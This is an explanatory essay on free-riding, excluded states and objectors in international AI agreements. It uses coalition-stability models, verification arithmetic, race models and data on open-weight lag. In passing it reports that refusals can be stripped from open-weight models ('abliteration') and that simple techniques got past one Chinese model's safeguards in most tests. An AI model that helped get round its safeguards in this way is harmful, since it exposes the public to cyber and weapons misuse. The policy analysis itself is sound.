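# Free-riding and excluded states in international AI agreements

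## What AI agreements ask of states, and who is inside them

An international AI agreement is an arrangement between states that limits, or sets conditions on, how they and their companies build, sell or use artificial intelligence. It binds only its members, the states that accept its obligations. Suppose ten states agree that no company on their territory may release a powerful AI model before an independent laboratory has tested it, for example to see how much it would help someone trying to make a biological weapon. An eleventh state hosts a developer that skips the test and sells its model or posts it for public download. By that evening, people in all ten member states are using it. The members have paid for the laboratories and accepted the delays, and their companies have lost customers, but their citizens are about as exposed to the risks as they were before.

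What the ten can do about this depends a good deal on why the eleventh is an outsider, meaning a state that is not a member. A free rider could join but prefers to benefit from the safety that the others' testing provides without doing any testing itself. An excluded state is one that the ten never invited, turned away, or left out when they wrote the rules. An objector could join but refuses because it thinks the aim or the terms are wrong. Governments rarely announce which of these they are, and one government can be a mix of the three. Participation means accepting the agreement's obligations and compliance means keeping them, so a state can participate without complying.

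### What an agreement can restrain

The most discussed target of AI agreements is training. Developers train a large model by running huge quantities of text and other data through a network of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and correcting those numbers a little at a time. This requires compute, the specialised chips and data centres that train and run AI models, and the amount of computation used can be estimated. A common rule of thumb is C ≈ 6 × N × D, where C is the number of arithmetic operations in the training run, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. Llama 3.1, which Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, so its training took roughly 6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³), or 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations.

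The European Union's AI Act already presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training has passed 10²⁵ operations. An international agreement could set a similar threshold and forbid training above it, or allow it only under licence. The threshold would be meant to catch frontier models, those at or near the highest capability reached so far, without restricting the rest of the industry. It would be a rough measure because better methods get more capability out of the same computation, and members would have to keep lowering it for it to remain effective.

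A second target is the release of weights, the trained parameters stored in ordinary computer files. A company that keeps the files on its own servers and sells access can refuse a customer or withdraw the model. A company that publishes them has made an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Meta did this with Llama 3.1, and nobody can now recall the copies. Users can also strip out the refusals that a developer trained into the model. In the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, November 2026), nine governments and nine companies acknowledged that risk, including a stripping technique called abliteration, and in the same clause spoke of preserving the benefits of open-weight development. An agreement could require dangerous models to be tested before release, or ban their release, but the Paris signatories did neither.

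States can also ban particular uses of AI without restricting the technology itself. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, urged the UN Security Council on 23 September 2026 to start with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Such a ban requires very little of governments that never intended to use AI this way, so nearly every country might join. It is also hard to verify, because a forbidden use of a model looks like any other use from the outside. Amodei also called for evaluation and verification systems.

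Agreements on chip exports work differently. Members agree to stop their own companies from selling advanced chips, or the machines that make them, to certain outsiders. The aim is to restrain those outsiders, who never agreed to the limits and experience them as imposed.

### What restraint costs, and who gains

A state that accepts limits on frontier AI gives up some revenue and speed, and may have to let inspectors see things it would rather keep secret. The larger fear is of falling behind. Researchers at Uppsala University (2026) argue that mid-sized economies face two bad options. They can adopt foreign frontier systems and depend on whichever states control them, or limit adoption and risk falling irreversibly behind, at the extreme losing whole economic sectors and their military credibility. The researchers favour a third course, in which these countries pool their resources and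 build frontier models together. That gives the researchers a reason to overstate the dangers of the first two, but governments do fear falling behind.

States have different interests in an AI agreement. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026) argues that the US, which hosts many of the largest AI companies, has no incentive to constrain them by international agreement when it could regulate them at home, and that it currently prefers to shield them from any regulation. The paper also argues that China cannot accept verification that gives third parties access to confidential model weights and training processes. Many poorer states have no frontier developers to restrain and care more about getting access to AI at all. Consistent with this, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports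 that governments were the only group to put capacity-building first in the consultations before the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI, while most other groups put safety first.

The benefits of a testing agreement are spread more widely than its burdens. If testing in ten states prevents an engineered epidemic, or stops a developer from losing control of a system that then attacks networks abroad, every other state is safer too. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, told the Security Council meeting that individual countries cannot contain the risks of frontier AI. A state with no frontier developer can sign a testing agreement and benefit from it while taking on almost no burden, whereas a state with several leading developers bears most of the burden and gets the same protection. Export restrictions work differently because their main benefit,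 a lead over rivals, goes to the members, while outsiders bear part of the burden.

### Inside the tent

Diplomats often discuss membership in terms of a crude joke attributed to Lyndon Johnson. The US president is supposed to have said that he kept J. Edgar Hoover, the powerful and feared director of the FBI, because it was better to have him inside the tent pissing out than outside pissing in. Johnson did exempt Hoover from compulsory retirement in 1964, but the evidence that he made the remark is weaker. The *New York Times* printed it in October 1971, and the journalist David Halberstam included it in *The Best and the Brightest* in 1972, both at second hand and well after Johnson had left office.

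One argument for including a difficult state is that a member has something to lose if the agreement fails, and the other members can at least see what it is doing. But a difficult member can also water down the rules, block decisions and learn what the others know, and membership doesn't guarantee that it will cooperate. Both arguments came up in 2023, when Britain's decision to invite China to its AI summit at Bletchley Park caused a dispute. How much each one matters depends on what the agreement requires its members to do.

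### Who is in which arrangement, December 2026

AI agreements mostly require little of the states that join them. Wilkinson and colleagues found in March 2026 that most existing efforts go no further than transparency, risk classification or voluntary restraint, and that few try to constrain the development of frontier capabilities, their deployment across borders or their military use. The autumn's declarations have not changed that. Strong agreements, under which members would give up something valuable while outsiders carry on, are still largely hypothetical, so evidence about how outsiders would behave has to come mainly from other fields.

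**The United Nations** has the widest membership. The General Assembly set up the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, and the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which has 40 expert members. All 193 UN member states had a place at the Dialogue, which Tanner and colleagues describe as a first for an international AI forum. No state has to limit anything. The panel's co-chairs chose not to make policy recommendations because they thought doing so would politicise the evidence. The Dialogue's present mandate covers only one more session, in New York in May 2027. The US sent a working-level official to Geneva, who spoke about adoption and economic growth.

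**The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence** is a treaty that binds the states that ratify it once it is in force, which requires five ratifications, at least three of them from Council members. It opened for signature in September 2024. The UK, Norway, Israel, the US and the EU were among those that signed on the first day, and Canada and Japan signed later. Parties must keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The treaty excludes national defence, allows exemptions for national security, and lets each party choose how to deal with private companies. It doesn't limit training or regulate the release of model weights, though parties must assess whether some uses call for a moratorium or a ban. China took no part in the drafting, so it cannot sign the treaty. After the treaty enters into force, the Council's Committee of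 Ministers may invite China to accede, but only with the unanimous consent of the existing parties. China is therefore an excluded state by the definition above, whether or not it wants to join.

**The World AI Cooperation Organization** is China's project and has its headquarters in Shanghai. China says its purpose is international cooperation and global governance. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026, including Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil, Venezuela, ten African states and twelve Asian states, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). The US is not a member. Stan (2026), in *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*, calls the agreement a treaty, which suggests a firmer legal form than a summit statement. But such a treaty obliges its parties to support and run the organisation,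 which is a much smaller commitment than holding back a model.

**Pax Silica** is the American counterpart, and reports of its size differ because it has two declarations. The US State Department launched it in December 2025 with a nonbinding declaration on securing the supply chains for chips, AI and rare minerals. Ten more partners, including Germany, the Netherlands and the EU, joined at a summit in June 2026, bringing the total to 24. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) records the EU's signature. The San Francisco Declaration of 15 November 2026 is separate and more detailed, and has ten signatories: Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates, the UK and the US. Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026) takes those names from the State Department's release.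 India was outside the original grouping, as NE Global's *U.S. launches "Pax Silica" initiative to unleash AI potential* noted, so an outsider can become a founding partner of the next stage in under a year.

The ten agreed to protect sensitive technologies from theft and illicit transfer, to enforce their national controls more strongly, and to work through five proposed working groups. They did not agree on a common list of controlled technologies or a legally binding export regime against China, according to 凤凰网's *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site Phoenix. The report also relays the *Financial Times*' expectation that Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission would sign within days. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) adds that the declaration does not name China and leaves its implementation open.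 Beijing still sees the declaration as aimed at China, and Science and Technology Daily's *A Political Pact Cannot Put Brakes on Global AI Cooperation*, an editorial in a Chinese state newspaper, attacks it as an exclusive bloc. Pax Silica protects its members' control over the inputs to AI but does not slow their own AI development.

The September 2026 **Call for Control of Frontier AI Models** (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) comes closer to restraint. Its text lists 22 names from the European Commission and 20 countries, including Germany, Canada, Australia, Kenya, South Africa, Singapore and Türkiye. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) put the count at 21 countries a day later. The leaders call for mandatory testing before deployment, shared reporting of serious incidents, and a study of whether to create an international institution that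 could set standards and enable verification. These requests bind nobody, including the signatories.

The Hague Insider's *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia push for tougher AI* (2026) identified the US and China as missing from the statement's signatories. The statement remains open for signature, so neither is formally excluded. The US looks more like an objector than a free rider, because an executive order of June 2026 provides for voluntary access to American developers' new models for up to 30 days before release and expressly disclaims any licensing regime. Tanner and colleagues note that the UN panel put the US share of computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers at about 75% and China's at about 15%, which leaves about 10% for all other countries, including the signatories. The US and Chinese governments have held their own talks in 2026.

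A state's absence from one arrangement is a poor guide to whether it has joined others. Australia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates signed both the September call and the San Francisco Declaration, and Kazakhstan signed the call and joined Pax Silica. Joining several arrangements is easy while membership requires so little. A report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, found many middle powers joining everything, and Science and Technology Daily cites the report with approval.

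The **Paris Declaration** of 9 November 2026 is the closest thing yet to the ten-state agreement imagined at the start. Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the UK signed it, along with nine companies. The developers committed to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, to build in ways of shutting down models under their control, and to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", which leaves them considerable discretion. The declaration sets no penalty for breaking these commitments. Neither the US nor China signed. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI did, but Google, Meta and every Chinese developer did not. The US is therefore in the position of the eleventh state, although some of its companies have joined. Those companies can stop complying whenever they wish, and the US government has no duty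 under the declaration to hold them to their commitments or to ask the same of their competitors.

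## Free-riding and how many states a voluntary agreement can hold

The US and China stayed out of the Paris Declaration, but if the signatories' testing keeps a dangerous model off the market, Americans and Chinese will be safer too. Economists call a benefit like this a public good. One party's enjoyment of it does not use it up, and no one can stop others from enjoying it. *Fifty Years after Samuelson's "The Pure Theory of Public Expenditure"* (Pickhardt 2009) recounts how Paul Samuelson set out the theory in a 1954 paper on what he called "collective consumption goods". Samuelson was mainly concerned with the first property, and textbooks later added the second, largely under Richard Musgrave's influence.

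Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025), in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, give a stable climate and a low risk of world war as examples of global public goods. They contrast these with a satellite network, which is a club good because its owners can withhold it from non-members, and with ocean fish, which are hard to keep fleets from catching but which other fleets can no longer catch once one fleet has taken them.

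People who will benefit from something whether or not they help provide it have a reason to leave the work to others. This is the free-rider problem, the central subject of Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Olson argued that it gets worse as a group grows, because each member bears the full burden of its own contribution but receives a smaller share of the benefit. He made an exception for what he called a privileged group, in which at least one member gains so much from the good that it would provide all of it alone. For example, a company that runs most of the ships on a dangerous coast may build a lighthouse itself, even though its rivals can use it for free. Blomquist and colleagues think great powers might behave this way over AI safety, enforcing standards that mainly serve their own interests but also protect other countries. But they warn that great powers acting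 separately could speed up the race between them.

### Outsiders, and members that do not comply

Free-riding explains only some absences from international agreements. In the 1990s, ships flagged in Belize and Honduras caught Atlantic bluefin tuna while the members of ICCAT, the treaty body for Atlantic tuna, held their own fleets to quotas. Both countries were free riders, because they could have joined and their ships profited from fish that members had agreed not to catch. On AI, the US is closer to an objector. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) records Vice President JD Vance's warning at the February 2025 Paris summit that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry". A government that believes this does not think it is getting something valuable for free. China is an excluded state in the case of the Council of Europe's AI convention, which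 it had no part in drafting.

How members can fairly respond to a state's absence depends on the reason for it. In *International Cooperation and the International Commons* (1999), the economist Scott Barrett argues that sanctions are acceptable only against free riders, because some countries have no interest in the good that a treaty protects and forcing them to help provide it would not necessarily be fair.

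The US never ratified the Kyoto Protocol, the climate treaty of 1997. Canada ratified it and accepted a target of 6 per cent below its 1990 emissions, but in 2005 it was about 30 per cent above that target, according to Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*. He holds that a climate treaty must attract states, get them to comply and demand large cuts, all at once, and that satisfying only one or two of these conditions is easy. The UN's framework convention on climate change had almost every country as a member and perfect compliance, but it required nobody to cut emissions. The UN's Global Dialogue on AI resembles it, because it is open to every member state and isn't binding. Free-riding can persist in arrangements like these even when every state is a member, and Barrett observed that it then takes the form of every member doing too little.

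### Ten states and a stable agreement of four

No authority above states can make them join a treaty or stay in it, so a treaty has to be self-enforcing, meaning that its members must prefer staying to leaving. Barrett (1994) modelled such treaties in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, using a test that economists had devised for price-fixing cartels. Under this test, as worded in *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (Grabisch, Parilina and colleagues, 2026), an agreement is internally stable if no member would do better by leaving and externally stable if no outsider would do better by joining. In Barrett's model, states first decide whether to join. The members then set their restraint together to maximise their combined payoff, and each outsider maximises its own.

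In an example with ten identical states, a state that restrains its AI developers loses 3.5, and every state, including that one, gains 1. A state acting alone would lose 2.5 overall, so without an agreement no state restrains its developers and they all get 0. If an agreement has k members and they all restrain their developers, each member gets k − 3.5 and each outsider gets k. The members will carry out the agreement only if they gain as a group, which requires at least four members.

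| Members | Each member gets | A member that left would get | Each outsider gets | All ten together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 (nobody restrains) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0 | 4 | 26 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 4 | 5 | 32.5 |
| 8 | 4.5 | 7 | 8 | 52 |
| 10 | 6.5 | 9 | – | 65 |

Four is the only size at which members restrain and no state gains by joining or leaving. If one of the four left, the other three would each be giving up 3.5 for a benefit of 3. They would stop restraining, and the state that left would get 0 instead of 0.5. An outsider stays out because it already gets 4 and would get only 1.5 as the fifth member. A fifth member would leave for the same reason, because the remaining four would continue to restrain. With four members, the ten states get a total of 26, compared with 65 under full membership. At every size the outsiders do better than the members, so each state wants the agreement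 to exist but would rather not be in it.

*Self-enforcing regional vaccination agreements*, which applies the same theory to infectious disease, describes a coalition that rewards a country for joining by doing more and punishes it for leaving by doing less. This hurts the coalition as well as the country that leaves. In the ten-state example, the punishment works only on the four, since only their departures would make the others stop.

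When restraint costs more, the stable agreement is larger, but states have less to gain from it. At a cost of 8.5, nine members would be stable, and the ten states would get 13.5 out of a possible 15. At a cost of 1.5, full membership would be worth 85, but the stable agreement would have two members and produce 17. Barrett found the same pattern in richer models, that cooperation is often hardest to achieve where it would do the most good, and called it depressing. With twenty states instead of ten and the original cost of 3.5, the stable agreement would still have four members, and it would capture a fifth of the possible gain instead of two fifths. Grabisch and colleagues report that the pioneering models, including Barrett's, typically produced stable agreements of two or three countries. Later work put the limit at four when benefits and costs take the quadratic form that economists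 often assume.

These small numbers depend on how far ahead states look. Under the test, a state thinking of leaving expects all the others to stay. Parkash Chander and Henry Tulkens, among others, assume instead that a single departure ends the agreement. All ten states would then stay, because each gets 6.5 with the agreement and 0 without it. But if one left, the other nine could still get 5.5 each by carrying on, and it is hard to believe they would give that up. Diamantoudi and Sartzetakis took a middle course, in which a state works out which others would leave after it.

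In the ten-state example, this makes eight members stable as well as four. If one of the eight left, the remaining seven would get 3.5 each, and another would leave, hoping to end up outside an agreement of four, where outsiders get 4. Two more would leave for the same reason. The first state to leave would therefore end up with 4, less than the 4.5 it gets as a member, so it stays. The theory thus gives good reason to expect some states to stay out of a costly AI agreement, but it predicts how many much less reliably.

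### When inspectors make mistakes

A government could also join an AI agreement and secretly continue the work it prohibits. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposal from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, lists both countries outside the agreement and covert state-backed projects inside it as risks. Barrett thought that a credible punishment that keeps states from leaving would also keep them from cheating, because the worst a cheat can do is behave like an outsider. This assumes that the other members can see who is cheating, and with AI they often couldn't.

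Suppose that inspectors catch a cheat half the time and wrongly accuse an honest member one time in twenty. In the four-state agreement, a member that secretly stops restraining saves 3.5 and loses the 1 that its own restraint was worth to it, a gain of 2.5. A penalty F deters cheating if the extra risk of paying it outweighs that gain:

(0.5 − 0.05) × F > 2.5, so F must be more than about 5.6.

An honest member gains only 0.5 from the agreement. It will want to belong only if false accusations cost it less than that on average:

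0.05 × F < 0.5, so F must be less than 10.

Any penalty between 5.6 and 10 satisfies both conditions. If inspectors wrongly accuse honest members one time in ten, no penalty works, because it would have to be more than 6.25 to deter cheats and less than 5 to keep honest states in the agreement. Catching more cheats lowers the minimum penalty. Making fewer false accusations also lowers the minimum, and it raises the maximum. The same calculation applies to a developer deciding whether to accept a voluntary licence.

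### Is restraint a public good?

The model was made for pollution. AI differs from pollution in ways that could make cooperation easier or harder.

A state that restrains AI development keeps some of the benefit. A government that has models tested before release protects its own hospitals and banks first. Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, argues that a state which scraps its safety rules to win the race damages its own security, since it exposes itself to cyberattacks and disinformation and later makes it easier for small groups to obtain biological weapons. He adds that the resulting lead does not last, citing a fall in the performance gap between American and Chinese systems from nine to two per cent in thirteen months. If he is right, restraint is partly in each state's own interest. In the ten-state example, a state whose own restraint was worth 4 to it would restrain without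 a treaty. The argument is persuasive for testing and incident reporting, which are a fairly light burden. It is weaker for a cap on training, which would burden a leading developer heavily and protect foreigners as much as its own citizens.

An outsider gains more by free-riding on an AI agreement than on a climate treaty. A country that keeps polluting while others cut back saves money, but one that keeps training frontier models while others stop also gains a military and commercial lead, which its government may value more than the savings. In *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) found no clear example of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology for which they had no ready substitute. This is a strong reason to doubt that major powers would accept a cap on frontier training, but it is less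 relevant to rules for models that companies sell to the public.

### Prisoner's dilemma or assurance game

Without an agreement, each of the ten states does better by not restraining itself, whatever the others do, although all ten would prefer mutual restraint. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and Abraham, Kavner and Moon model the AI race this way in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. In an assurance game, also known as a stag hunt or trust dilemma, a state prefers to restrain itself if it is sure that others will, and to race if it fears that they won't. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable, so governments can end up racing although none wants to. Robert Jervis analysed arms races in both forms in 1978, as *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) notes. Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that a race to superintelligence,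 AI far beyond human ability, is a trust dilemma because it is so dangerous for everyone.

The size of a stable agreement depends heavily on what states know about the danger. Suppose each of the ten states would lose 10 in a disaster, and everybody knows that it will happen unless all ten restrain. A state that expects the other nine to restrain will give up 3.5 to avoid losing 10, so full membership is stable. Suppose instead that nobody knows how many states must restrain to prevent the disaster, and any number from one to ten is equally likely. Each extra state that restrains then cuts the chance of disaster by 10 percentage points, which is worth 1 to every state. These are the payoffs of the original example, so the stable agreement again has four members.

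*Collapse, social tipping dynamics, and framing climate change* credits Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg with showing that uncertainty about a threshold turns a coordination game back into a prisoner's dilemma. Laboratory games support this. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* reports that groups playing for money usually stay on the safe side of a threshold when they know where it is, and that cooperation collapses when they don't, though even an uncertain threshold produces more restraint than none. Governments may not behave like laboratory volunteers, but they also face an uncertain threshold, because nobody knows at what capability AI would escape control or how many states would have to hold back to prevent it. Agreeing that the danger is grave may therefore not be enough to turn the race into an assurance game.

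Some researchers have put numbers on the choice facing two rival powers. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, study agreements backed by chips that could prove how their owners use them. They give continued cooperation a value of 1, and give both defeat and catastrophe a value of 0. Neither side gains by breaking the agreement when

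W × (1 − D) × P < 1,

where W is the value of winning the race, D the probability that racing ends in catastrophe, and P the chance that the first state to defect goes on to win. With their suggested values of 1.5 for W and 0.1 for D, the agreement holds as long as P is below 0.74. If winning is worth 2, the limit drops to 0.56.

The formula also applies to joining. A leader with an 80 per cent chance of winning expects 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.08 from the race and stays out, but if the risk of catastrophe were 20 per cent instead of 10, it would expect 0.96 and join. The trailing state could also offer it concessions to join. Aarne and Petrie concede that governments would probably rather lose to a rival than be destroyed by AI, which makes racing more tempting than their model suggests.

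*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a race in which catastrophe can be worse than defeat. It assumes that racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, and it measures the loss from a catastrophe on a scale where a safe win is worth 1. For two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all race, with little doubt about what it takes to build superintelligence, the paper's formulas imply that both race if the loss would be less than about 1.6. Both pause, whatever the other does, if it would be more than about 8.9. In between, they are in an assurance game, where each state does best by matching the other's choice. If one state is far enough ahead to have a 90 per cent chance of winning when both race or both pause, it pauses whatever the other does once the loss passes about 1, while the state behind keeps racing until the loss reaches about 3.7.

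In Aarne and Petrie's model, the leader is the reluctant party because the agreement takes away its likely victory. In this model, a leader that pauses alongside its rival keeps its lead, so the laggard is the reluctant one. An agreement that froze each country's position would presumably appeal more to the US than to China, and one that evened out their positions would appeal more to China.

Roussel and colleagues also argue that a pause is becoming more likely because people increasingly fear losing control of AI. Much of their evidence is open letters and opinion polls, which don't show how governments weigh catastrophe against defeat. They also cite the Biden administration's 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. Two of them work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. Their model has only two players, and they expect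 that adding more would leave less room for a pause.

### Unequal states

The example assumes ten identical states, but real states differ. Grabisch and colleagues describe work by Pavlova and de Zeeuw in which countries have different benefits and costs. It produced large stable agreements, but only by including countries that contribute little to the common good, so emissions hardly fell. AI agreements already show a somewhat similar pattern. The September 2026 call for mandatory testing has many signatories, but without the US and China they hold little of the world's AI computing power. In Just Security's *The Tragedy of AI Governance*, Simon Chesterman argues that those with the most leverage over AI have the least interest in regulating it, and vice versa.

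Inequality among states can help if one large state gains enough from restraint to act alone, which would make the states what Olson called a privileged group. A country with half the world's frontier developers might gain 5 from its own restraint where an ordinary state gains 1. Its costs would also be larger, so whether it acted would depend on whether gains or costs grew faster with size.

### Repeated dealings

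States deal with each other repeatedly, so a state that breaks an agreement can expect others to respond later. Game theorists have proved that if players are patient enough, the threat of future punishment can sustain cooperation even in a prisoner's dilemma. Barrett objects that the proof assumes players can't renegotiate, which governments do all the time. With two states this matters little. The victim can stop restraining for a while as the offender restrains alone, and since the victim gains from this, it has no reason to forgive early. With ten states, if nine stop while the offender restrains alone, each of the nine gets a payoff of 1 instead of the 6.5 it had under full cooperation. They would soon agree to overlook the offence, and the offender knows this. Barrett concludes that a treaty among three or more states that can renegotiate may be unable to sustain full cooperation.

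Because the US and China dominate AI computing, the two-player case is more relevant to AI than to the climate. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, analyse two AI firms that can change speed at any time while safety research advances at a fixed rate. Once the leading firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. If the risk is low, racing is the only equilibrium. At intermediate levels, the firms may either race or keep to the pace of safety research, and at high levels racing is no longer an equilibrium.

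If two firms start level with each other and with safety research, both do better by keeping to the safe pace forever than by racing forever when the effective risk exceeds (1 − g) × (α − β), where g is the speed of safety research as a fraction of the firms' top speed and α − β is the rate at which profits grow when both firms race. For example, if safety research moves at half of top speed and profits grow by 20 per cent a year when both race, the safe pace is better for both firms when the effective risk exceeds 10 per cent a year.

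Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the US and China. They find that restraint is harder to sustain when a firm can hide new capabilities until it releases them, because it can build a longer lead before its rival reacts. Governments would face the same difficulty if they could not monitor each other's laboratories. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, finds that accumulating risks of misuse and loss of control could create conditions for cooperation. All of this depends on other states remaining too far behind to affect the outcome.

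### Waiting until enough states have joined

Treaties often contain a clause that delays their entry into force until a minimum number of states have ratified. In the ten-state example, a minimum of ten would give every state a reason to ratify if the clause were sure to be kept, because each would get 6.5 if all ten ratified and 0 if any refused. But if one state refused, the other nine could drop the clause and get 5.5 each, while the state that refused would get 9. A state that expects the others to do this therefore does better by refusing. Even if all ten ratified, the clause would have no further effect once the treaty was in force, and any of them could later withdraw.

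Grabisch and colleagues find that making members pay to leave can enlarge the stable agreement. In the example, a member of any agreement larger than four gains 2.5 by leaving, so an exit fee above 2.5 would keep all ten in. The fee would not attract states that haven't joined, so it would need to accompany the minimum. Collecting it from a departing sovereign state would also be difficult, though perhaps members could pay a deposit when they join.

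Kyoto had such a minimum, requiring ratification by 55 countries, including developed countries that produced 55 per cent of the developed world's 1990 emissions. Barrett judges that this did little to change behaviour. After the US refused to ratify, the treaty depended more on the remaining large emitters, and Canada and Japan insisted on generous credit for their forests and other carbon sinks before they would ratify. These credits helped bring in members but weakened the treaty. The European Community also tried making its own action conditional on that of others. In 1992 it proposed a carbon and energy tax on condition that other rich countries adopted one too, and dropped the proposal when they declined.

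A state can also promise to match what others do, unit for unit or in some other proportion. *Combating climate change with matching-commitment agreements* shows that such promises can support cooperation if they are binding, but are not credible if states are free to go back on them.

A minimum number of ratifications would be a poor condition for an AI agreement's entry into force, since dozens of states could ratify without any of them hosting a frontier developer. A minimum share of the world's compute would be better. On the UN panel's figures, a requirement of 90 per cent could not be met without both the US and China, which would reassure each that the other was bound. It would also give each a veto, and there would be no restraint until both had ratified, which could take years, as Kyoto took more than seven to enter into force.

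## How AI from outside an agreement reaches its members

In the ten-state example, outsiders benefit from the members' restraint but do nothing to undo it. Developers outside an AI agreement could undo much of it, because their products cross borders easily. Leakage is the share of the members' restraint that is lost because the restrained activity moves to outsiders or grows among them. No agreement restrains frontier AI yet, so most of the evidence comes from how companies have behaved. In 2026 some American developers delayed or restricted their most dangerous models while Chinese competitors carried on.

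### Services sold online

A developer that keeps a model on its own servers can sell access to anyone with an internet connection and a means of payment. Zhipu AI, a Chinese company known abroad as Z.ai, released GLM-5.2 in June 2026. By the end of that month, the model was among the ten most used of the more than 400 on OpenRouter, according to *Chinese AI is now on par with Anthropic in terms of cybersecurity* (2026), an article on ChinaTechNews. Some of that use may not have involved Chinese servers, since GLM-5.2 is also open-weight and other companies can host it.

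Low prices help AI from outside an agreement reach its members. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by Britain's AI Security Institute, a long simulated cyberattack cost about $85 to run on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, compared with $46 on GLM-5.2 and $1.19 on DeepSeek V4-Pro, both Chinese models. DeepSeek's model did not get as far through the attack.

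Release delays also help outside models reach members. *GLM-5.3*, an article in the AI newsletter Interconnects, says that American companies tend to take months to release their models, and that Chinese laboratories use those months to keep improving theirs. It calls this probably the largest reason that Chinese laboratories stay near the frontier. An agreement that made members test every model before release would lengthen the delay, and some customers would go elsewhere. According to the article, demand for the American models has remained strong enough for the companies to wait. A smaller developer in a smaller member state may not be able to.

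Members have more control over online AI services than over any other AI that reaches them from outside the agreement. They can forbid their own companies to buy from an untested provider, and a provider that wants their business has a reason to accept their tests.

### Open-weight models

Once a developer has published a model's weights, there is no provider to negotiate with. How much this matters to an agreement depends on how far these open-weight models are behind the best closed models, which developers keep on their own servers. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag by finding the first day a closed model on public sale scored at least as high as a given open-weight model on a broad index of capability. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. A closed model had reached its level 93 days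 earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

Other measurements give somewhat longer lags. *Open-weight models*, a page of findings by the American research group Epoch AI, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months. For hacking ability, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which Epoch AI published in October, puts the lag at six to seven months. In July, AISI had found a lag of four to seven months. GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier on 70 short hacking tasks. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it matched a closed model released nearly seven months earlier.

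AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025, so open models have been catching up on hacking. The trend in general capability is less clear. Raschka puts the lag at release at 71 days for Llama 3.1 in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. All of these figures compare publicly available models, and Raschka points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

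A lag of this size can limit what voluntary restraint achieves, as one case shows. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could build complete cyberattacks on its own, and gave access only to trusted defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. In September Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that Z.ai's next model also had strong abilities of this kind. In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards 64 to 100 per cent of the time.

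The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and has an interest in making its own caution look wise. But Epoch AI's tests point to the same conclusion. In a controlled experiment described in *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026), GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. It worked from security fixes that had been published but had not yet reached users.

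In August, Z.ai was still letting only selected security partners use GLM-5.3, in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). By 17 September, an American government testing centre was describing the model as open-weight. Anthropic's restraint therefore gave defenders a valuable head start of about five months, but it did not stop others from getting the capability.

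If a rule delayed members' models by a month or two for testing, those models would still come out first, because the delay would be shorter than these lags. But if a cap held members at one level for several years, outsiders who kept up their present pace would publish a model at that level within months and then go past it.

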